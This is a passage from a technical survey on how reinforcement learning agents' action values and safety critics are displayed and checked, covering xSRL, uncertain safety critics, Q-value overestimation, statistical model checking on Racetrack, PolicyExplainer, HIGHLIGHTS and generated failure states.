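| | Certain 40 | Gamble | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Average of the worst tenth of returns | 40 | −100 | No reliable estimate |
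| Mean minus two standard deviations of the estimates | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Crash probability | 0% | 30% | No reliable estimate |

A safety critic can also cover a danger that the reward leaves out, but only if somebody thinks of that danger. An engineer who remembers the pedestrian crossing can assign a cost to it and train a critic for the existing policy, without changing how the policy drives.

Many safety critics discount future costs, so they too understate the danger of distant crashes. At a discount factor of 0.95, a crash that is certain to happen in twenty steps has an expected cost of 0.36, the same as a 36% chance of crashing immediately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead trains a critic to predict the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. The crash in twenty steps then counts in full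 with a horizon of 25 steps, but not at all with a horizon of 15. This limit is at least easy to state beside a map, because readers can understand "chance of a crash within 25 steps" without knowing about discounting.

### xSRL: reward and risk in one graph

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, combine a safety critic with a summary of the whole policy. They train two critics for a finished policy: Q_task estimates future reward and Q_risk estimates future safety costs. Each has its own discount factor, so the risk estimate can look further ahead than the reward estimate. Training needs only records of what the policy did, not access to its internal structure. (The printed training formula for Q_risk leaves out the immediate cost and the discount, presumably by mistake, since a critic that always gave zero would satisfy it perfectly.)

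The two numbers for a single state and action form what Shefin and colleagues call a local explanation. The global explanation is a graph from their earlier method, CAPS, which they build in several steps:

1. The user supplies simple statements about states in plain English, and the program records up to 500 steps of the policy's behaviour.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar states, and a further step chooses a grouping that predicts the policy's transitions well and stays readable.
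3. Each group becomes a node, labelled with a combination of the user's statements. Arrows between nodes show the actions and how often they lead from one group to another.

xSRL adds the average Q_task and Q_risk to every node. If the agent has a separate safety policy that can take over from its main one, xSRL also labels each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy made most of the choices in that group. A developer can then see whether the agent turned away from the goal because its safety policy intervened.

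Unlike a Racetrack map, the graph doesn't require states to have two position coordinates. But averaging the risk within a group can hide a single dangerous state. If nine states in a group have a risk of 0.02 and the tenth has a risk of 0.9, the node shows about 0.11. A developer who looks only for high-risk nodes would miss that tenth state.

Shefin and colleagues call a state safety-critical if the action the policy chooses has a Q_risk above a threshold. This definition includes states in which every action leads to a crash, which Huang and colleagues don't count as critical. It excludes states with only one safe action if the policy takes that action, though Huang and colleagues do count these.

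To look for weaknesses, the developer records 500 runs, builds the graph and picks out the states with the highest risk. In another 500 runs, a second policy, trained to cause harm, takes over at some of these states. The developer builds a new graph from these runs and compares it with the first to see where the risk rises and how the agent fails.

The developer can then add a *shield* without retraining the policy. Whenever Q_risk for the policy's chosen action exceeds a threshold, a safety policy picks the action instead. The threshold depends on the task, and Shefin and colleagues suggest setting it by trial. A third graph shows whether the shield worked and whether it created new problems.

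They tested this on a simulated task, Navigation 2, in which an agent steers past obstacles to a goal. Attacking half of the targeted states reduced the agent's safety, the share of time it acted safely, by about 72%. Agents with a shield or another safety method withstood the attacks better. The test confirms that harmful actions in high-risk states reduce safety, but the main results include no attack on randomly chosen states, so they don't show how much the risk estimates helped find the weak points.

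The risk numbers in the graphs were also rather inaccurate. Shefin and colleagues compared them with the values for the agent's actual behaviour in about 2,000 steps and found normalised errors between 33.2% and 62.8% for five versions of the agent. The paper's introduction gives the error as less than 33.5%, which holds for only one of the five. A developer can use these numbers to decide where to look first, but a node's risk of 0.3 does not reliably mean a 30% chance of a crash.

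### When a safety critic is too cautious

Missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so many safety critics are designed to overestimate risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) adds a term to the training objective that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses the highest estimate. If they predict costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the method uses 0.6, while the mean is 0.25. A viewer who sees only the 0.6 can't tell whether all four critics predicted danger or only one did.

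Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe But Not Sorry* that this kind of caution can inflate or flatten the estimated costs. If nearly every action looks dangerous, the policy gets little guidance about which way to move to become safer. A map of these costs would also fail to show a viewer where the hazard begins.

The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) concentrates caution where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. It computes an uncertainty score u for each training example, based on how strongly a small change to the example would alter the critic. The weight of the cautious term is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the average for the current batch. A familiar action with u = 0.1 and a below-average predicted cost gets a weight of about 0.1, while an unfamiliar one with u = 10 and an above-average predicted cost gets 4.8, about fifty times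 as much.

After each update, USC also refines the estimates for the most uncertain examples. It interpolates a cost from similar examples with confident predictions and moves each estimate towards that cost, while limiting how far the critic can change.

Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with the true costs in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car has to reach a goal among hazards. Lower numbers are better:

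| Mean error in | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and steepness of changes in cost | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and unsafe areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness of hazard boundaries | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

The conservative critic's map was the most diffuse, which supports the objection, but it best reproduced the overall contrast between safe and unsafe areas. An engineer who wants to know where a hazard begins would do better with USC's map. The comparison covers only one task, though.

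USC's effect on behaviour was less clear. It had the lowest average cost in three of six tasks. In CarButton1, where a car has to press buttons among hazards, its cost was nearly 40% lower than that of an agent without any safety method, but slightly higher than the conservative critic's (6.01 compared with 5.57). Its reward was also higher than the conservative critic's (6.38 compared with 5.48). The costs varied so much that the difference in cost between the two critics may be due to chance.

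The refinement step can also hide a small hazard that the agent has never visited. If all the familiar states around the hazard are safe, interpolating from them would give it a low cost, and the map would show it as safe road. A display of USC's costs should therefore mark the states where the estimate comes mainly from interpolation.

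## How are the displayed values checked against what the policy does?

The glyph tool draws the network's outputs, which are predictions of return. A long outward spike means that the predicted return is high, usually because the car is predicted to reach the goal. An engineer has to run the policy to find out whether the car gets there.

### Values outside the possible range

Some errors can be detected without running the policy. With the rewards that Groß and colleagues use, true values must lie between −100 and 100, so an output of −1,500 is wrong by at least 1,400 points. Clamped glyphs hide such errors, so the viewer needs the full-range version or a count of the out-of-range outputs.

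A value inside the range can also be wrong, and a tighter limit catches some of these errors. If the shortest route from a cell to the goal takes 20 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, no action there can be worth more than 100 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 83. An estimate of 95 must therefore be wrong, although it lies within the reward range. A simple search of the map finds how long the shortest route is.

Groß and colleagues do not explain why some outputs fell so low. One known cause of impossible values is a feedback loop in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two states. All rewards are 0, so both states have a true value of 0. Their estimated values are w for the first state and 2w for the second, where w is the only weight.

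Suppose that w starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and training updates only the first state, which leads to the second. The target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the update raises w. The second state's estimate rises by twice as much, which raises the next target. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to its target, w passes 100 after 50 updates. If w starts at −1, it falls below −100 just as fast.

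Deep Q-learning combines three features known together as the *deadly triad*: the network uses the same weights to estimate values for different states, its training targets depend on its own estimates, and the training data contain states and actions in different proportions from those the policy would produce. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, warns that deep Q-learning's value estimates can diverge even if training samples every state and action often enough.

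To measure how often this happens, van Hasselt and colleagues trained networks on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. Their rewards and discount factor ruled out any true value beyond ±100. With plain Q-learning, estimates left that range in 61% of runs. They often exceeded a million before shrinking back to plausible sizes, and none became infinite. In a stack of glyphs from successive training stages, early layers could therefore show impossible values even if the final layer looks normal. Training was more stable when the targets came from an older copy of the network, as they do for the Racetrack agents in the first section.

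### Why the highest value tends to be too high

Even when all the estimates are within the possible range, the highest one can be predictably too high. Suppose all nine actions have a true value of 0 and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each action's estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the nine averages about 1.5, because it is the one with the largest upward error. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the highest estimate is about 15 points too high on average.

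The spike for the greedy action is the most likely to be too long, because taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated. This bias is largest where the actions are nearly tied. If one action leads by much more than the size of the errors, the maximum almost always picks that action, and its error averages out to zero. The highest value is therefore least trustworthy in the undecided states that an engineer might search the map for.

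Q-learning passes the bias on to earlier states, because each target includes the highest value in the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bias of 15 points in that highest value adds about 15 points to the value of an action that leads to that state. If all nine actions in the earlier state inherit this bias and have new errors of the same size, the highest value in the earlier state is about 30 points too high.

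*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that this bias does not require independent errors. If all m actions have the same true value and the errors add up to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. For nine actions and a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 points, C is 100 and the bias is at least 3.5 points.

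The three researchers also measured the bias in practice. They trained networks on six Atari games, ran the resulting policies and averaged the discounted returns that followed each visited state. Without bias, this average would match the average of the networks' highest action values in those states. Standard deep Q-learning's estimates were consistently higher than the returns, and far higher in some games. In two games with extreme overestimation, the score dropped when the overestimation began.

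*Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by training two sets of estimates. One set picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't automatically enter the target. Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver propose for neural networks, uses the older copy of the same network as the second set instead of training another.

The copy shares many of the network's errors, so some of the bias remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared predicted values with achieved returns in 57 Atari games and found that Double DQN overestimated in all but one. Their method, which trains two value functions on different samples of the data, reduced overestimation in 42 of the games. When they used two completely separate networks, the estimates were often too low. An engineer therefore can't correct a display by subtracting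 a fixed amount from every value, or even assume that the values are too high.

More accurate values do not guarantee a better policy. Of the three architectures that Nagarajan and colleagues tested, the variant with separate networks overestimated values the least but also had the lowest overall score.

### Actions the policy rarely tries

Comparing predictions with achieved returns tests only the values of the actions the policy took. In a Q-Glyph, that is usually one value out of nine. The other eight are the least reliable, but the viewer needs them to judge how clear or critical the choice is.

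Late in training, an agent may gather little evidence about non-greedy actions. In the training schedule that Gros and colleagues used in 2020, the agent acts at random with a probability of only 0.0001 after about 9,200 runs, so it picks any particular non-greedy action about once in 90,000 steps. If it then visits a state 1,000 times and its greedy action there stays the same, the chance that it tries a given alternative even once is about 1%.

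The estimates for the alternatives still change because the actions share most of the network's weights. When training corrects the value of the greedy action, it also shifts the other outputs, and no new experience corrects those shifts. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) cites earlier work reporting that even a frequently visited state can keep a wrong value when its target depends on another state that the agent does not visit.

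Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed the effect of missing data by fitting polynomials, instead of a neural network, to the exact values of sampled states. The errors were larger where the samples were further apart. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but made larger errors between them, so a network that fits its training data perfectly may still be wrong about untried actions.

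Training also corrects some overestimates more readily than underestimates. If the network overrates an action enough to rank it first, the policy takes that action and the result lowers the estimate. The policy avoids actions that the network underrates, so those errors can persist. This would fit the outputs Groß and colleagues found, which went only slightly above 100 but fell below −1500, though they did not test this explanation.

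### Running a trace from a suspicious glyph

Clicking a glyph in the tool starts a trace from that glyph's state. The trace follows the policy, so it tests the greedy action and the decisions after it. To test a rejected action, the user has to start a trace from the state that action would lead to.

For example, a car is at cell (5, 5), moving east with velocity (1, 0), and the glyph gives a value of −80 to accelerating north. That action would take the car to cell (6, 6) with velocity (1, 1), so the user can select that velocity, click the glyph in that cell and watch what happens. If the car repeatedly reaches the goal from there, −80 is probably far too low. The wet road does not complicate the comparison much, because a failed acceleration takes the car to (6, 5) with its old velocity, whichever of the nine actions the policy chose.

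A single trace is weak evidence because chance affects the outcome. If the crash risk is 10%, about nine in ten traces will show no crash, and an engineer would need 29 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A crash does not prove that a high value is wrong either. If a car has a 10% risk of crashing and a 90% chance of reaching the goal on the next step, the correct value is 80.

### Deep statistical model checking

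Deep statistical model checking turns such runs into probabilities. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, apply it to Racetrack as follows:

1. The engineer writes the task as a formal model, which contains the states, the actions and the probability of each result.
2. The checking program passes the current state to the network, which returns the action it ranks highest.
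3. The model applies the action, including the chance that the acceleration fails. The program goes back to the previous step until the car reaches the goal, crashes or has taken 10,000 steps.
4. The program repeats the whole run many times and reports the share of runs that reached the goal or crashed.

The program stops when the estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability with 95% confidence. An estimated crash risk of 5% therefore means a risk between about 4% and 6%. By the usual approximation, this takes about 3,500 runs if the true probability is 10% and 9,600 if it is 50%. Outcomes that are almost certain need fewer runs, which explains why Gros and colleagues found that partly trained policies took the longest to check. Policies with little training crashed quickly, and well-trained ones reached the goal reliably.

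Repeating the procedure for every cell produces a heat map of crash or goal probabilities. On a small track, Barto-small, the crash probability was mostly below 10% but higher at the left turn before the goal. On two larger tracks, Barto-big and Ring, it exceeded 50% over significant areas. In these experiments, each acceleration failed with a probability of 20%.

Such maps reveal problems that don't appear in the training score. On Barto-big, 20,000 more training runs slightly raised the average return, but the probability of reaching the goal fell below 25% in an area near the start. On Ring, a policy that always started training from the start line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to use the upper part of the track. The network still outputs nine values for every state in that part, and a Q-Glyph would draw them the same way as well-trained values.

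A crash map alone can make a useless policy look safe, because a car that stands still for all 10,000 steps has a crash probability of 0. The engineer should therefore also look at the probability of reaching the goal. If 60% of runs reach the goal and 5% crash, the car is stuck or driving in circles in the remaining 35%.

### Limits of the check

The error bound applies to each start state separately. Each estimate has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01, so errors that large can be expected in up to about 30 of Maze's 606 free cells. One odd-looking cell may therefore be due to chance, and the engineer should check it again before looking for a cause.

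Rare crashes are also hard to measure. An error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish a crash risk of 0.1% from no risk. To estimate a 0.1% risk to within 10% of its value, the program would need about 380,000 runs from each start state.

The heat maps of Gros and colleagues start every car at rest, which leaves out most states. Checking all 73,326 states of Maze with 3,500 runs each would take about 257 million runs. The glyph tool evaluated the action values of all these states for ten policies in 3.2 seconds. An engineer can therefore use the glyphs to choose start states for the runs, as long as some runs also start from states where the glyphs look harmless.

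Exhaustive model checking avoids sampling error by following every transition the policy can cause, including the rare ones. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents one such method, which works for neural networks of any size. It needs discrete states and actions, and the policy must choose each action based only on the current state. Racetrack meets these conditions, but the number of states can become a problem. A version of Barto-big with each cell divided into 25 has almost 150 million states.

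Both kinds of check depend on the accuracy of the formal model. If the model assumes that one in five accelerations fails and the real figure is one in two, the probabilities will be wrong however many runs the program makes. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) recommends checking whether the simplified model still captures the important parts of the system. It adds that building the model is useful in itself because engineers have to examine the problem closely.

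### Where the crashes happen

When a start state has a high crash probability, the policy may make its mistake several steps later. For example, the car may drive well for twenty steps and then take a corner too fast. *TraceVis*, an earlier tool whose approach Groß and colleagues extended, therefore shows crash sites as well as start states.

The tool draws each cell of the track as a box whose colour and height show the probability of a crash when the car starts there at a velocity the user selects. Boxes on the walls show how likely the car is to crash at each point. The user can also view the traces. Because each start state has many, the tool sorts them by outcome, groups those that end in the same place, or merges them into arrows whose height shows how often the car takes each path.

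If many traces end at the same stretch of wall, an engineer can follow them backwards in *TraceVis* and inspect the Q-Glyphs along the way. At the last state from which the car could still have stopped, the engineer can see which action the policy should have preferred and how highly the network rated it.

### Counting near-collisions in traffic

Both tools assume that a Racetrack state consists only of a position and a velocity. This assumption no longer holds when there are other cars, because the state then includes their positions and velocities too, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of cars. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) presents a display for this case. The display uses recorded traces rather than action values, so it works for any kind of policy, although the policy tested was trained with deep Q-learning.

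The driving game adds traffic, ice, sand and broken road to Racetrack. For each recorded state, the program calculates how many steps remain until the agent would hit another car if both kept their current velocities. For example, an agent travelling at speed 3, four cells behind a car travelling at speed 1, would catch up in two steps. The count is 0 for a crash.

The map shows a round glyph with four rings at each position where such states occurred. The central ring stands for 0 steps to impact and the outermost for 3. Each ring's colour shows how many recorded states were that many steps from impact, and the inner rings are disproportionately large to draw attention to the most urgent cases. The user can filter the states by the agent's speed, the number of cars nearby, the distance to the wall or whether a crash followed, and then open the full trace.

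These rings look somewhat like a Q-Glyph but mean something different. A dark or bright ring at a junction shows that the agent was often close to a collision there, whatever its network predicted. The display can reveal a danger that the network has not learned. It does not show whether another action would have been better, and it covers only situations that occurred in the recorded runs.

The colours show totals, so busy places stand out. Twenty near-collisions in 1,000 visits would look worse than ten in 20 visits, although the second place is far more dangerous per visit. Walls appear only when the agent hits them, so the rings don't count near misses with walls. The assumption of constant velocity also means a count of 1 can describe either an unavoidable crash or a routine moment just before the agent brakes.

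### When values and outcomes disagree

For Racetrack, an engineer can compare the highest action value in a state with model checking results. Suppose that the goal is worth 100, a crash −100 and every other step 0. The policy's expected return is then at most 100 times its probability of reaching the goal and at least −100 times its crash probability. A state with a 40% chance of reaching the goal therefore has a true value of at most 40. If the glyph shows 80, the network overestimates the value by at least 40.

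Averaging the discounted returns of the same runs gives a more exact comparison. The table shows four hypothetical states, using a discount factor of 0.99. In the first and third, the car either reaches the goal on the tenth step or crashes on the fifth. In the second, it either reaches the goal or crashes on the next step.

| Highest action value | Goal probability | Crash probability | Average return | Conclusion |
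|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 60% | −21 | The network overestimates the value |
| 60 | 80% | 20% | 60 | The value is correct, but the policy is risky |
| −60 | 95% | 5% | 82 | The network underestimates the value |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | The value is correct, but the car never arrives |

A policy can show high values and still crash often for two reasons, which need different remedies. If the average return is far below the displayed value, the estimates are too high, and more training from the affected states may help. If the average return matches the displayed value, the policy is doing what it is rewarded for, and further training with the same rewards is unlikely to make it safer.

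The second case is realistic because engineers choose rewards partly to make training work well. Gros and colleagues set the crash reward between −50 and −20 because policies trained with a harsher penalty learned to stand still or drive in circles. At −20, the gamble from the previous section, with its 30% crash risk, would have a value of 64 instead of 40.

A high crash probability may also be unavoidable. Gros and colleagues took a policy trained on a road where 20% of accelerations failed and tested it on one where half failed. They calculated the best possible result for each cell. Near the goal, the policy matched that result, so retraining could not have improved it there. Elsewhere, the policy fell well short. Its action values still referred to the less slippery road, so they would have been too optimistic for this test even if they had been perfectly accurate for the training conditions.

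Values may also be low despite few crashes because the car is stuck, as in the last row of the table, or because the goal is so far away that discounting has shrunk its value. Neither explains a strongly negative highest value. If the crash probability is 5%, the true value cannot be below −5, so an estimate of −60 must be wrong.

If only the rejected actions have low values, those values may not disagree with what the policy does. A policy that always brakes in time can have a crash probability near zero even though all eight alternatives would be fatal. The engineer cannot confirm the alternatives' low values from ordinary runs, because the car never takes those actions, and has to test them separately by starting runs from the states they lead to.

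## What can be shown when states or actions do not fit on a map?

The glyph tool relies on the fact that four numbers describe a state in Racetrack and eight of the nine actions are directions on the map. Four numbers are no longer enough when the game includes other cars. Gros and colleagues, who added them in 2025, wrote that it is "very unclear" how to extend the earlier displays to deal with them.

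If each extra car on the Maze map drives one cell per step in one of four directions, it has 606 × 4 = 2,424 possible situations. By a rough count, adding one such car increases the number of states in Maze from 73,326 to about 178 million, and adding a second increases it to about 431 billion. At the speed that Groß and colleagues measured, computing the action values of ten policies would take about two hours with one extra car and seven months with two. The map would already fail with one extra car, because each glyph would have to represent 2,424 different states.

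A user could fix the other cars in place and look at that slice of the states. There are still nine actions, so the user could also open a Q-Glyph for a single traffic state. Neither option works for many other tasks. A patient's blood values have no position on a map, a choice between drugs has no compass direction, and a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways.

### PolicyExplainer's swatches and questions

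Mishra and colleagues built PolicyExplainer for states that are lists of named features. In one of their examples, HIV treatment, six features describe a patient: the numbers of healthy and infected cells of two types, the amount of free virus, and the strength of the immune response. The policy can give either of two types of drug, both, or neither.

An overview panel shows each state as a circle in the colour of the chosen action, with states that have similar features placed close together. Beside it, a list orders the states by criticality, the measure that compares the best action with the average one. The user drags across the list to select states, and each selected state appears as a line in a chart with one vertical axis per feature. Clicking a line shows the sequence of actions the policy would take from that state.

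Each state's action values appear as a row of coloured swatches, one per action, with a border around the chosen one. This layout suits any small set of actions because the order of the swatches has no spatial meaning. However, the swatches show values only by colour, so if the top two values are close, they look equal until the user hovers over the swatches to read the numbers.

The user can also click on the swatches to ask questions about the policy. To answer them, Mishra and colleagues fit a *decision tree*, a model that sends a state through a series of tests, such as whether the amount of virus is below some limit, and ends at an action. The tool supports three questions:

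- "Why this action?" The tool shows the tests that the state passed on its way through the tree.
- "Why not that action?" The tool finds the most similar state in which the policy takes the other action and shows the tests for both states together.
- "When does the policy take this action?" The tool shows the three sets of tests that cover the most states ending in that action.

Mishra and colleagues demonstrate the questions on StackBot, a robot that has to collect two boxes on a four-by-four grid and deliver them to a goal. It can carry both boxes at once, but the trained policy always fetches them one at a time. An imaginary user notices a run in which the robot, already holding a box, passes over the second one. The swatches for a similar state show that picking up the box has only a slightly lower value than moving on. The answer to "When does the policy pick up a box?" is that it does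 so only when the robot is carrying nothing.

This rule describes the behaviour accurately, but it doesn't show whether it is a mistake. The rewards suggest it is. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 20 for picking up a box, 350 for delivering one and 500 for finishing. If each box earns its own delivery reward, carrying both brings the same rewards in fewer steps, so picking up the second box should have the higher value unless the discount factor is very low. StackBot's values come from a simple weighted sum of features, and an error in that sum could easily reverse such a small difference.

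The tree is also less trustworthy for HIV treatment than for the box robot. Mishra and colleagues deliberately fit it as closely as possible, without testing it on new states, and it reproduces at least 99% of the policy's choices. They justify this by saying that they have access to every state. But the HIV features are continuous, and the tool uses only the 568 states ranked most important. The tree could fit all of these and still mispredict the policy's choice for a patient whose state falls between them.

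### What a similarity layout distorts

A flat picture cannot preserve the distances among states with six features. For example, seven patients can all differ from one another by the same amount, but when the tool draws them as circles on a screen, some pair will be at least twice as far apart as another, regardless of the arrangement. A gap between two groups may therefore come partly from the flattening, and two circles that touch may represent quite different patients.

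The distances also depend on units. Suppose one feature ranges from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 100,000. Without rescaling, a difference of 500 in the second feature, half a percent of its range, outweighs a difference of 80 in the first. Rescaling both to the same range solves this problem but treats them as equally important for the treatment, which they may not be. The choice of scale also affects the answers to "Why not?", because the tool finds the most similar state by the straight-line distance between the lists of features.

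A similarity layout would not show danger even if it perfectly preserved the distances between states. In the one-cell-wide corridor from the section on maps, a car two free cells from the wall has a crash risk of 10.9% at speed 2 and 100% at speed 3. These states differ only by one unit of speed, so the layout would draw them side by side, and in the same colour if the policy brakes in both.

A cluster of one colour shows that the policy treats similar states alike, but not that it treats them correctly. One HIV researcher who tried PolicyExplainer took a cluster as a sign of this consistency.

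Some visual methods in the survey by Saulières analyse the network's internal activity instead of the state's features. A layout based on that activity places states near each other when the network processes them in similar ways. If roads with and without a pedestrian ended up in the same cluster, an engineer would have reason to suspect that the network ignores pedestrians.

### Choosing a few states to show

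When there are too many states for any layout, a program can pick a few for a person to watch. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced the problem of summarising an agent's behaviour this way. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes it, the algorithm rates a state's importance by its value range, the highest action value minus the lowest. While the agent runs, the algorithm keeps a fixed number of states, replacing the least important one whenever a more important one occurs. The viewer sees each state in a short clip that includes the steps around it.

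This can fill the summary with near-copies. Suppose the collection has room for three states and holds two views of the same sharp corner, with importance 190 and 185, and a junction with importance 40. A third view of the corner, with importance 150, would replace the junction. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection. The third view is less important than the view of the corner it is compared with, so the junction stays.

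The importance measure strongly affects what the viewer sees. Outliers inflate the value range, so the values need clamping first. *I Don't Think So* (2021) mentions an extension of HIGHLIGHTS that uses the action gap, the highest value minus the second-highest. Of the hypothetical states in the section on confidence, this version would pick state D, which has one safe action, but not state C, which has two safe actions and two fatal ones. The original algorithm gives both states an importance of 190.

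Like a list of critical states, both versions leave out state B, where every action is bad. To find such states, an engineer has to search for states whose highest action value is low. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses more than the value range. It selects states for several reasons and shows sequences of relevant states.

### Generating states to order

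*HIGHLIGHTS* can select only from states that the agent has met. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate new ones, for agents that see their task as images. Their method has three steps:

1. They record 10,000 frames while the agent plays, with a one in ten chance of a random action at each step.
2. They train a generator to compress each frame into 100 numbers and rebuild it. Training punishes errors most where the pixels influence the agent's output, which keeps small objects such as the ball in the game Pong from disappearing. It also punishes a rebuilt frame for changing the agent's outputs.
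3. They start with a random set of 100 numbers and adjust it until the agent's outputs for the resulting image meet a chosen target. A penalty keeps the numbers close to those the generator learned to handle.

One target is a large difference between the highest and lowest action values, as in *HIGHLIGHTS*. Another is a low highest value, which finds states like B. To let small adjustments improve the result smoothly, Rupprecht and colleagues replace the highest value with a weighted average that favours high values:

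Σ qᵢ · exp(β qᵢ) / Σ exp(β qᵢ)

This gets closer to the true maximum as β increases. For state C, whose values are 90, 88, −100 and −100, β = 0.1 gives 89.1 instead of 90.

In the submarine game Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues generated states in which the agent's network gave a high value to one particular action. Many of the images showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, when the only sensible action is to go up. Such images appeared for every action, which suggested that the agent had not learned to resurface. In complete runs, the agent did die mainly by suffocation.

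In a driving simulation, an agent trained among careful pedestrians, who crossed at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Rupprecht and colleagues then generated states with a low expected return. Their 16 examples included traffic lights and other cars, but none showed the agent's car about to hit a person. When they tested the agent among pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran people over.

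The warning was the absence of pedestrians from the pictures, which only a viewer who expected to see them would notice. They could also be missing from a small sample by chance. If one in ten low-value states involved a pedestrian, 16 random examples would contain none about 19% of the time. The test in the second simulation was therefore an essential part of the evidence.

The generated images also need some caution. Rupprecht and colleagues checked them by letting agents play from reconstructed frames. The average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert, so the Q*bert images had lost something the agent needed. About 73% of the generated driving states differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. Such states can help find untested situations, but some may be impossible in the real task. A search for extreme outputs also tends to find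 the states where the network's errors are largest.

### Dangers that selection leaves out

A program that selects states by the policy's own values can miss a danger that the policy hasn't learned. Suppose a person stands in front of the car, and the network gives its four actions the values 90, 88, 87 and 86. The highest and lowest values differ by only 4, so *HIGHLIGHTS* ranks the state near the bottom. A search for low values also misses it, because 90 is high. PolicyExplainer has the same weakness in HIV treatment. It chose its 568 patient states by an importance measure from *HIGHLIGHTS*, so a patient whose treatment wrongly seemed unimportant would not be among them.

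Other selection rules reduce this risk. *I Don't Think So* picks states where two policies disagree and shows the steps before and after each one. This helps if at least one policy has learned to avoid the danger, but two policies trained among careful pedestrians may make the same mistake. Selecting states by outcome, as the near-collision display for traffic does, works even if the values are wrong, but the danger has to occur in a recorded run. An engineer can also list the known hazards, construct a state for each and look at its swatches. Four similar values with a pedestrian ahead would stand out immediately.

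### Maps of actions within one state

Sometimes actions have positions even when states do not. In *Learning Synergies between Pushing and Grasping with Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2018) trained a robot arm to pick up objects from a cluttered table. The arm can either grasp an object or push it 10 centimetres to make room for a later grasp. A camera provides a 224 by 224 pixel image of the table from above, with each pixel covering 2 by 2 millimetres. For every pixel, one network estimates the value of grasping there and another the value of starting a push there.

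The networks repeat this for 16 rotations of the image, which represent 16 pushing directions and 16 gripper angles. This produces 32 heat maps with a total of 1,605,632 action values for a single state, and computing them takes about 2.5 seconds. The robot carries out the action at the brightest pixel across all the maps.

A viewer can see at once where the robot would push or grasp and whether the bright spots lie on objects or on bare table. To compare directions, though, the viewer has to look back and forth between 16 maps. A single map could show the highest value at each pixel, with a short line for the best angle, but it would hide how much the angle matters.

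The maps look more detailed than they are. According to *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022), the system computes each map at 20 by 20 resolution and then enlarges it by a factor of 16. Neighbouring estimates are therefore about 3.2 centimetres apart on the table, and the colours between them are interpolated. Each of the robot's attempts also directly corrects the value of only one pixel, and the other values change only because they depend on the same network weights.

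As in Racetrack, a viewer needs to know the rewards. A successful grasp earns 1, any push that visibly changes the scene earns 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5. An endless series of pushes that shift objects without helping the robot grasp them would have a value of 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1, the same as one successful grasp with nothing after it. A bright spot on a push map therefore does not prove that the push will help the robot grasp anything.

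The board game Go allows a similar map, because each move places a stone on one of 361 points and a program can colour each point by the value of playing there. Go involves no chance, and Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that the optimal value function of such a game gives the outcome of every position under perfect play. A map of correct values would therefore need only two colours, one for winning moves and one for losing moves.

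Intermediate colours on a real Go program's map come from its imperfect estimates or from mistakes the players may still make. In Racetrack, by contrast, even a correct value can be intermediate, because the wet road leaves the outcome partly to chance. Go programs that search ahead also count how often they have explored each move. A map should show this count, since a move can have the same value after one simulation as after ten thousand.

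### Sampling continuous actions

A grid of pixels can show two dimensions, but one step of a typical robot arm has seven: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. With ten settings for each, there are ten million possible actions per step, so a display can show values for only a sample of them.

Sampling changes what the measures of confidence mean. If the value varies smoothly with the action, some other action is always almost identical to the best one and almost as good, so the true action gap is zero. The gap between the two best samples mostly reflects how close together they are. Criticality and the value range remain useful, but they depend on how the program draws its samples. The best sample may also be far from the best action. With five independent random samples, the chance that at least one is among the best 5% is 23%, and raising that chance to 95% takes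 59 samples.

Some robot controllers already choose their movements by sampling several candidates. *Hume* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and generates several candidate movements, usually five, each up to 30 steps long. A separate part of the network, the value head, estimates an action value for each candidate. The controller picks the candidate with the highest value, and a smaller network refines the movement while the robot carries it out.

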